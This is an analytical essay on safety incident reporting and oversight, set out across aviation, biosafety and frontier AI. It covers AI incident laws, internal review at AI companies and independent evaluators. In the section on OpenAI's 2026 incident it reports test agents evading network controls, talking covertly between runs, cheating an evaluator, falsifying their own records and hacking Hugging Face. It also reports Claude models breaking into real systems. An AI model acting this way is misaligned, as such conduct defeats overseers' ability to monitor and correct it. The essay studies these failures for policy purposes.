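Suppose a pilot misreads a confusing chart and climbs above the altitude a controller gave her. She describes the event on a NASA form and writes her name and address on a strip at the top. Two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics screen the report within five working days. They may telephone her for more information, and they combine her report with any others about the same event. They then return the dated strip as proof that she reported, remove everything that could identify her, and destroy the original. If they chose her report for full analysis, an anonymised version goes into a public database.

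The strip becomes useful if the FAA hears about the mistake from someone else, such as the controller. Under the federal regulation that Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded* reproduces, the FAA may not use the pilot's report in any enforcement action, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA can still find from other evidence that she broke a rule. However, it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists:

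- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The event did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she is unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She sent her report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have noticed it.

If a chart caused the mistake, NASA's analysts send an alert, without names, to an organisation that can correct it. NASA cannot order anyone to act, but after an alert in 2023 about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. The FAA agreed to correct two charts that differed on which way aircraft should circle while they wait. NASA also publishes excerpts from reports in a monthly newsletter, so that pilots at other airlines can learn from a mistake like the one a United crew made in 1974.

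### What 10,000 reports a month can show

The system received about 400 reports a month at first. By April 2026 it usually received more than 10,000 a month and had collected more than 2.3 million in total. February 2026 was quieter, with 8,846 reports, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. NASA issued 36 alerts that month.

These reports are good at revealing what kinds of hazards exist. A single credible account of a misleading chart justifies checking the chart, and a few hundred accounts of distracted crews can show how the distraction usually begins. NASA says the system considerably influenced the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential cockpit activity during critical phases of flight. NASA also acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

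The reports cannot show how often a hazard occurs. If pilots file 40 reports of runway confusion at one airport and ten at another, the first may be more confusing, or it may just have more flights or more conscientious pilots. Annual reports fell by 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, but the drop does not show whether each flight became safer. The waiver also distorts the numbers, because it gives pilots an extra reason to report mistakes the FAA could punish them for.

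Smaller schemes have the same difficulty. The Air Charter Safety Foundation received 210 reports from its members in January 2025 and 146 in June. The foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that better weather, fewer holiday flights and safer flying may explain the decline, but members may also have become less willing to report.

Reading the reports takes expert time. Linda Connell, then the system's director, said in an older InvestigateWest article that her staff reviewed every report within three days but could fully process only about 20% of them. Her budget had not grown since 1997.

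### A version for laboratories

Other countries and industries have copied the system. Britain set up a similar one for aviation in 1982, and NASA now runs one for American railways. Gillum wants his proposed national biosafety agency to run an anonymous version for biological laboratories, modelled on those in aviation, shipping, nuclear power and the drug industry, though he does not explain how it would work.

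*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the research organisation GovAI, proposes a central registry of incidents and near misses in work that combines AI and biology. The registry would build on existing channels, such as those of the Federal Select Agent Program, but accept reports from more people. GovAI expects AI to help hobbyists, newcomers and under-resourced laboratories attempt more ambitious biology, often at the margins of the current rules. These groups probably have the least experience of reporting accidents, and many have no biosafety officer to report to. NIH's draft policy of August 2026 would create a national centre to take confidential reports of near misses.

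Gillum uses the word "anonymous", but a reporting system can be either anonymous or confidential. NASA's is confidential. Its analysts know who the reporter is until they have finished with the report, so they can ask her questions and give her proof that she filed it. An anonymous system might attract more people who are afraid to report, but its staff could not ask whether a hose had been locked into place, and a reporter could not later prove that she deserved leniency. The confidential model is probably better for laboratories.

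Removing names from reports would protect scientists less than it protects pilots. Few laboratories study how H5N1 influenza spreads between ferrets, so if a trainee reported that a respirator hose came loose during such an experiment, many virologists could guess the source. The analysts could shorten the report to "a hose came off a powered respirator in an animal room". That would warn other laboratories with the same equipment, but it wouldn't show how dangerous the event was. The trainee's supervisor would know who had reported it in either case.

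The analysts could also wait for similar reports from other places and publish them together. In aviation they would not wait long, since thousands of crews fly the same types of aircraft to the same airports. Laboratories differ much more in their organisms, equipment and procedures, so a second report of an unusual failure might take years to arrive. A national system would therefore be most useful for equipment that many laboratories share, such as respirators, safety cabinets and needles, and less useful for novel experiments, including some of the most dangerous ones.

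Scientists also fear for their funding. The FAA can promise pilots who report incidents that it will waive its own penalties, but nobody in biology can make researchers an equivalent promise. A researcher might have to worry about NIH, the select agent regulators, her university and, in Boston or Cambridge, the city, and a waiver from one would not bind the others. She might also reasonably fear that, under the July 2026 policy on high-risk research, a candid report of a near miss would become evidence that she had recognised a danger too late.

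Publicity may discourage reporting as much as penalties do. UW–Madison reported its loose hose to several federal bodies, and more than three years later it was defending itself against a national newspaper and members of Congress. A safety officer elsewhere could conclude that it is wiser to classify an incident as not reportable. Yet people who live near a high-containment laboratory have a legitimate interest in its accidents, and laboratories can use confidentiality to hide them.

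Aviation's exceptions suggest a compromise. Institutions would have to report infections, exposures and releases publicly, and the authorities could punish deliberate violations. A scientist who promptly reported an honest mistake that harmed nobody would receive confidentiality and a waiver of punishment, signed by everyone with the power to punish her. It would still be hard to decide which incidents must be reported publicly and which could stay confidential, as the argument over "potential exposure" in Madison showed.

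### AI incident laws

California was the first American state to require AI developers to report safety incidents. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of incident:

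- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
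- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

Only the last kind can occur without anyone being harmed. If a thief copied a model's weights, this law would require the developer to report it only if someone was later hurt.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. California said the incident did not meet the threshold in its AI safety law, SB 53, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI, which had disclosed the attack itself, then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wanted a narrow definition,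 limited to conduct that could get past an outsider's security controls and compromise that outsider's confidential information. The word "could" might extend the definition to some near misses.

The governor signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act shares California's definition of catastrophic risk but sets a shorter reporting deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer must report a critical safety incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. From 2028, the office must submit a yearly report that recommends any changes the law needs.

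The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the general-purpose models with the greatest potential for harm to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay" (Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*). A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines for these reports. Providers have two days if they know or reasonably suspect that their model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. They have longer for other serious incidents, up to 15 days depending on severity. These include serious harm to a person's health, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

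The European code requires a company to report near misses only when they are probably connected to a serious incident. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that a company reporting a serious incident must include any patterns it has noticed that are probably connected to it, such as data on near misses.

No authority appears to have published a count of the AI incident reports it has received. California's first anonymised summary is due in 2027. The available figures measure other things. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that OpenAI announced on 30 September 2026 that it had notified 100 outside organisations possibly affected by its models' misbehaviour. In November the governor's office referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped from testing environments.

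### The missing second channel

| | Aviation (ASRS) | California | New York, from 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Any individual, voluntarily | The developer must, and the public may | The developer must, and the public may | The provider must |
| Near misses | The main purpose | Only certain kinds of deception | Only if they count as critical safety incidents | Only as data linked to a serious incident |
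| Deadline | 10 days to qualify for the waiver | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Two to 15 days under the code |
| Who receives it | NASA, which cannot punish | The emergency services office | An office that also oversees enforcement | The AI Office, part of the Commission, which enforces |
| Protection from penalties | A waiver under four conditions | No waiver | No waiver | No waiver, but a report is not an admission of wrongdoing |
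| Who learns from it | Whoever can fix the hazard, and the public | State and federal officials, with a yearly summary | Other government bodies, with a yearly summary | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

Comparing the AI laws with ASRS is a little unfair, because airlines must also report accidents through a separate channel. The AI laws resemble that mandatory channel, but they have no counterpart to ASRS.

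Suppose an AI agent in a company's test finds a password and tries it on an outside server, which happens to reject it. Nobody is harmed, so the company can fix its test environment and tell no one. Another developer may be using the same software with the same flaw. Even if the company did report the event, California's law provides for sending reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but not for warning other developers. The second developer would not be warned about the flaw, just as TWA was not warned about the hazard it faced in 1974.

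An engineer who noticed the attempt would have few places to report it. SB 53 protects certain employees who disclose a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A rejected password is probably neither, although pilots report similarly small failures to NASA every day.

A confidential reporting channel for AI should protect the employees who report and keep their reports out of enforcement, while leaving the company liable for any harm. AI companies might ask for the same leniency as pilots, since they face fines of up to $1 million per violation (CalMatters, 2025) and California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack the company had disclosed (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). But the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) would not have shielded an airline in a comparable position, because it excludes accidents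 and crimes. Companies also have a weaker case for leniency than pilots do. A pilot may die from a dangerous mistake, so she has strong reason to be careful even without the threat of a fine, whereas a company can save money by taking risks that fall mainly on others.

As in laboratories, it would be hard to keep sources anonymous, because so few companies build frontier models that competitors could often guess who filed a report. The channel would also need a neutral host with enough expertise to tell a trivial glitch from a warning. A state report published in November 2026 recommends expanding incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, lists how to sort incident information among the early choices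 that will shape the system for years. NASA's analysts have more than 600 years of combined aviation experience, and California would have to compete with the companies filing the reports to hire analysts with similar expertise in AI.

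## Oversight inside frontier AI companies

An incident law works only after a company decides it has had an incident. At frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general AI models, insiders make that decision and almost every earlier one. They write the safety standards, test the models against them and judge whether the results are good enough. A UN scientific panel has noted that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own technology, according to UNRIC's *AI explained*.

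### From training run to release

The first checks on a model come during training. In one stage, reinforcement learning, the company gives the model huge numbers of tasks and rewards it for success. The model often works as an agent, taking a series of actions on a computer without a person approving each one, so the company keeps it in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to stop it from reaching anything else. Staff then test the model's abilities, including dangerous ones such as breaking into computers, and look for misalignment, the pursuit of aims its developers did not intend.

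Employees often start using a model before the public can. In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a *Risk Report* that covers unreleased models as well as released ones. It describes a review before internal deployment, automated monitoring after the fact, software that blocks some actions immediately, and reviews of changes to the company's code.

In these reports, Anthropic explains why it believes its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The company published a trial version in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, with one review by two colleagues and another by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August 2026 report ran to 186 pages and raised the company's rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".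 It includes Claude's review of the misalignment argument.

It is easier to find out what a company tested before releasing a model than who approved the release. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, an internal advisory group made recommendations, the company's leadership decided, and a committee of the board oversaw the decisions. Anthropic's policy of the same year left the final judgement to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". Everyone involved in these decisions worked for the company or sat on its board. Anthropic has since changed how it governs and reviews its risk reports. OpenAI has dissolved its Preparedness team, which watched for catastrophic risks, and given the team's duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

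By the time a company decides whether to release a model, its employees may already have used it for months. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that rules tied to public release miss the risks of using AI to develop more AI. The incidents that caused the most alarm in 2026 happened during training and testing.

### What OpenAI's engineers noticed in May

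In May 2026 engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised traffic on the company's systems. They did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. This account comes from a brief that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body set up by the UN General Assembly, published on 21 September, and which Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Who Can Say No?*

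Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and they broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody directed the individual steps. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents were using and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

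Unexpected traffic often comes from something ordinary, such as a badly configured server, and an engineer who assumes this is the cause will fix the server and move on. Wiping the message board was a similar fix. It removed the channel but presumably not whatever had led the agents to use it. As with the loose hose in Madison, the people closest to the work classified what they had seen, and no outsider could question their classification at the time.

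OpenAI then invited two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. They spent six days on site between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, and some joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned task.

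Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and did so on a small scale in roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. An overseer who relies on an agent's transcript therefore needs another record that the agent cannot alter.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and excluded everything before 26 June, its own inquiry, and its plans for preventing a repeat. The investigators therefore could not examine the most important question for oversight, which is why the signs in May had led to nothing. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published its own findings on the same day as METR. METR had not seen these findings beforehand and did not check them.

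METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. It had over a thousand very long transcripts to read and gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it thought were often unreliable. It also acknowledged that its staff knew a report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

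The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* stresses that METR never presented this as a comprehensive investigation of root causes. METR wants independent researchers to do such investigations after serious incidents. According to The Decoder, the researchers would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. The UN panel concluded that the fact that OpenAI stopped this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems.

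OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found signs that models might have reached the internet, according to IT Brief New Zealand. An AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems after being told they were in a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic says the search missed a fourth case, from January, which staff found while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR.

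Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those without finding another case as serious. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 years of full-time work. Companies therefore have little choice but to use AI to check AI, even though the checking model may share the weaknesses of the model it checks.

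### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI's check before release worked better in September, when the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

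The decision shows that OpenAI's insiders can stop a release that already has a date, at least two months after an embarrassing incident. But the circumstances were favourable. Staff could compare the bad test result with an existing standard, and the company had to decide by a known date. In May the engineers had only some odd traffic, with no standard to compare it with and no deadline forcing anyone to decide what it meant.

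Shelving a release also does not by itself prevent employees from using the model or stop agents based on it from running in further tests. The delay set OpenAI back fairly little, because it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It is harder to know whether the company would hold back a model for a year while a competitor sold something similar.

### METR's October review of Anthropic

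*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an outside assessment of Anthropic's argument that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The three METR researchers worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes.

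Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. Their agreement will therefore not hold for long, since Anthropic is working to make its models more capable.

They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to believe that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could not have known this, which is a strong argument for letting outsiders see the full report.

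The August report disclosed some embarrassing lapses. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists one in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic failed for eleven months to notice a gap in the classifiers, or automated filters, that help prevent chemical and biological misuse. The company deserves credit for reporting these lapses, but the failures weaken the argument that insiders reliably know what is happening in their own systems.

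Reviews like these can change a company's reasoning even when the reviewer has no formal power. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic planned changes to the text, which METR also reviewed.

### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of frontier models. He committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders with lasting access comparable to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Companies that signed a White House accord also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

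This went further than earlier arrangements, in which companies agreed to one exercise at a time. For example, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a one-month pilot assessment of the agents they used internally, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Anthropic provides the team's six members with equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can publish their conclusions without a company veto, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive material. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting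 firm Accenture.

METR found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a pilot exercise, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Testing one system is useful but narrower than the lasting access Altman promised.

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the Risk Report and extensive other unpublished data for the review. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

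In a companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

| METR review | What METR could see | What the company could do to the text |
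|---|---|---|
| OpenAI incident, August | Over a thousand transcripts and the agents' messages | Redact unpublished information |
| Anthropic on misalignment, October | The internal risk report | Veto or redact |
| Anthropic on automated research, November | The private report and extensive other data | Redact unpublished information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |

More access has thus given evaluators better evidence, but the public cannot always see it. Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the race more dangerous. However, readers have to largely trust METR's judgement, and METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

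In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the investigators of the OpenAI incident, considers it premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with settled rules, but there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. If evaluators keep their evidence private, other researchers cannot help develop one.

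The evaluators cannot stop a training run or a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that in most AI companies an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot halt anything. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison overstates the power of embedded evaluators, because a bank supervisor represents a government that can impose penalties, while METR is there at the company's invitation.

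SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR, and because METR is too small and too close to the company. METR has disclosed conditions that financial auditors could not work under: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them.

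Gyges wrote this a month before METR's team began working inside Anthropic, and METR's disagreement with the company over the warning threshold suggests that working closely together has not stopped METR from speaking out. The point about authority still holds, as it did for the social scientists who worked in laboratories. Evaluators have one advantage over those scientists, because expelling METR now would cause a scandal. But the threat of scandal works only when evaluators can explain publicly what they found, so the terms for redaction are almost as important as access.

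### The proposal in "Who Can Say No?"

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as requiring someone who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it has done, and who has something to lose by failing to act. Companies currently build the models and decide what to do with them, evaluators check some of the work, and nobody outside the companies has the authority to stop it. The paper proposes three measures.

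A named person would be responsible for each consequential decision, including the standing instructions that agents carry out. Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still undo the decision, and it would later add what happened. The record would cover choices made long before a release, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. If OpenAI had kept such a record, it would have had to name the person who judged the traffic in May unimportant.

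An outside supervisor with authority to stop work would read the full record, and the public would see a summary. The supervisor would keep objectors' names confidential so that junior employees could object without damaging their careers. The name of any manager who overrode a warning would be public.

The company would also publish how long it takes to build a model and how long it takes to check one. Suppose a company finishes a new model every eight weeks, while the only qualified team of evaluators needs 12 weeks to examine each one. The first report would arrive 12 weeks after its model was ready. The sixth would arrive 32 weeks after its model was ready, and by then the company would have built four newer models. The published figures would reveal this backlog before anyone had to prove that a particular model was dangerous.

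A company could improve its figures by checking less thoroughly, so someone would have to define what counts as a check. The supervisor would be the natural choice, but the paper leaves creating that role until later. For now, it proposes only that companies start publishing their figures, which one company could do alone and without slowing down. A contract would then give an outsider the power to stop work, and eventually a law would make the arrangement binding.

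To support starting small, Rosenbacke and colleagues examined 50 older mechanisms, including the football referee and the cord that any Toyota worker can pull to stop the production line. Almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. This evidence is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because a list of established mechanisms leaves out small rules that never developed further.

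The paper is more convincing about how to recognise an empty promise. A company's answer should name a decision-maker, a date and a number that others can measure. It should also identify a stop that someone has used or tested, or admit that there isn't one. OpenAI could cite the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra as a stop it has used, and add who made the decision, who objected and how many other decisions changed after a challenge.

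Naming one person could also produce a scapegoat, or make managers so cautious that they refuse anything difficult. Rosenbacke and colleagues try to prevent both by having reviewers judge whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings in writing, whatever the outcome. A manager who did both would have a defence if a reasonable decision turned out badly.

### The oversight gap in automated research

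Checking could fall further behind building because AI now does much of the building. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. Leading meant completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the results. The person can do this without understanding how the results work.

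Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can change both. Agents work quickly and produce more experiments and code for people to review, and each decision may matter more if progress speeds up. Researchers who no longer write code may also lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors.

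Automation can also narrow the gap. Agents leave extensive logs, and a company can watch them continuously, which human employees would not accept. AI may make fewer mistakes than people and can help find those that remain. Researchers who hand over routine work could spend the time on oversight, though Chan and colleagues concede that these researchers might use it to build more capable models instead.

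They propose measurements that could show which effects are stronger. A company could start by recording how its researchers spend their time, what its agents have permission to do, and how often it relies on AI for high-stakes decisions. With more effort, it could count attempts by AI systems to subvert its research, and check how long serious errors went unnoticed and who had reviewed the work. Any one of these figures could mislead, but a company that relied more on AI for high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in its work would have good reason to worry.

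Companies could give the more sensitive figures to governments in confidence. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some related measures, such as how often people intervene in an agent's work, but that neither has proposed a threshold that would trigger limits.

The proposed comprehension audit is meant to supply a stopping rule. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains a model, and question the people responsible for it, much as in a doctoral examination, without letting them use AI. They would have to explain the design thoroughly and show they knew the results well, but would not have to explain the model's inner workings, which nobody in the field yet understands well. If they failed, they would pause that work and any release that depended on it until they had fixed the problem. After repeated failures,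 the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything.

Some company staff might find such an examination uncomfortable. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code. Bodkin and colleagues also analysed leading open-source AI projects and found that the amount of code was rising while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. This is only indirect evidence about frontier companies, and the drop in comments could partly reflect cleaner code or better automated review.

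Comprehension audits, like random audits of researchers' attestations in biology, would be more reliable at revealing a general problem than at catching a single dangerous change. They would also slow research, and a company under pressure might coach its staff to pass. Still, an auditor can find out in an afternoon whether anyone understands a training method, while nobody yet knows how to establish that the resulting model is safe.

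### The case for internal control and the people who left

Companies have reasonable arguments for making most decisions themselves. Their employees know the models best, and few outsiders can tell when a test result is misleading, for instance because a model behaves well only when it suspects a test. Insiders can also act quickly. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests within a day, without first having to explain the problem to a regulator. Some information about models would also help criminals or competitors if it became public.

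These are good arguments for a strong internal safety team but weaker ones against outside authority, because a company can keep the power to stop its own work while someone else holds it too. Secrecy justifies limits on what evaluators publish, but Anthropic itself cites the need for secrecy as a reason to let them see more. OpenAI's engineers had plenty of expertise in May, but they might have benefited from a colleague who had no deadline and a duty to ask what the traffic was.

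Large financial commitments make it harder for people inside a company to stop or delay a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. A safety officer who wants to delay a model works for a company that has committed to huge spending and whose leaders believe competitors would carry on regardless.

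Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September. Coxon accused the companies of racing towards systems that can improve themselves and of "gambling with our lives". David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left OpenAI soon afterwards and called its culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

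Outsiders cannot easily check such general criticisms, and someone who resigns in protest is unlikely to give the most favourable account of a former employer. But Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads its work on stress-testing alignment, holds similar views about the danger. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and has said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning systems far more capable than people. He and Coxon disagree mainly about whether someone who believes this can do more good inside the company than outside it.

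An employee who resigns can speak more freely but loses access to the evidence, and the company loses someone who might have objected to its next decision. *Who Can Say No?* proposes confidential objections, which would let employees challenge a decision without leaving if the supervisor who received the objections could act on them.

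## Licensed private verifiers

METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, and no government has approved it as a verifier. Several American states have begun to build a more formal system, in which the state approves private bodies to check AI developers and can withdraw approval from those that do it badly.

### Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, set out an early version of this idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In their model, a government decides which outcomes it wants, such as a maximum number of serious injuries per million miles for self-driving cars. Private regulators, which can be companies or non-profits, devise ways to achieve those outcomes, such as risk assessment tools or monitoring hardware, and apply for a licence. The government licenses several of them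 and requires each developer to buy the services of one. In a later version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the government could also authorise a private regulator to fine its own customers.

Competition should reward regulators that find cheaper or less disruptive ways to keep people safe, but it could equally reward those that settle for less safety. Hadfield and Clark reply that regulators would not compete on how well they achieve the public goal, because each could get and keep a licence only by showing the government that it achieves that goal.

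That reply is convincing where officials can measure the outcome, as they can with road injuries. With AI catastrophes, a strict regulator and a lax one would have the same clean record until the first disaster, so officials would have to rely on a substitute, such as safety test results. But it is "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

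*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws heavily on Hadfield and Clark, proposes that private bodies develop the technical standards as well as do the testing and monitoring. It argues that advanced AI will change how regulation works, and that competing organisations can help society discover new methods.

### SB 813 and the liability shield

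California state senator Jerry McNerney's bill SB 813 originally gave developers a strong incentive to get certified. Under the March 2025 text, the attorney general would approve private certifiers. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, its developer would have a defence against any lawsuit that did not allege intentional misconduct.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), illustrates the effect with a hypothetical company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not hold either the company or the software's developer liable.

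The analysis also warned that certifiers competing for customers would have a reason to lower their standards. Each certifier would audit its own independence, and the attorney general could not modify the certifier's plan. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations, including itself, were qualified to become certifiers.

McNerney agreed to weaken the shield, and the final law weakened it further:

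| Version | Who approves the verifiers | What certification or an audit does for a developer in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The attorney general | Defeats any claim except one of intentional misconduct |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | The attorney general, with new conflict-of-interest rules | Creates a presumption of due care, which contrary evidence can overcome |
| Law signed in September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | Counts as relevant evidence but does not decide the case |

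The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes an intermediate version of the bill that would have created a state commission on AI standards. The legislature dropped the commission before the governor signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the agency has until 1 January 2028 to write its criteria for "independent verification organisations".

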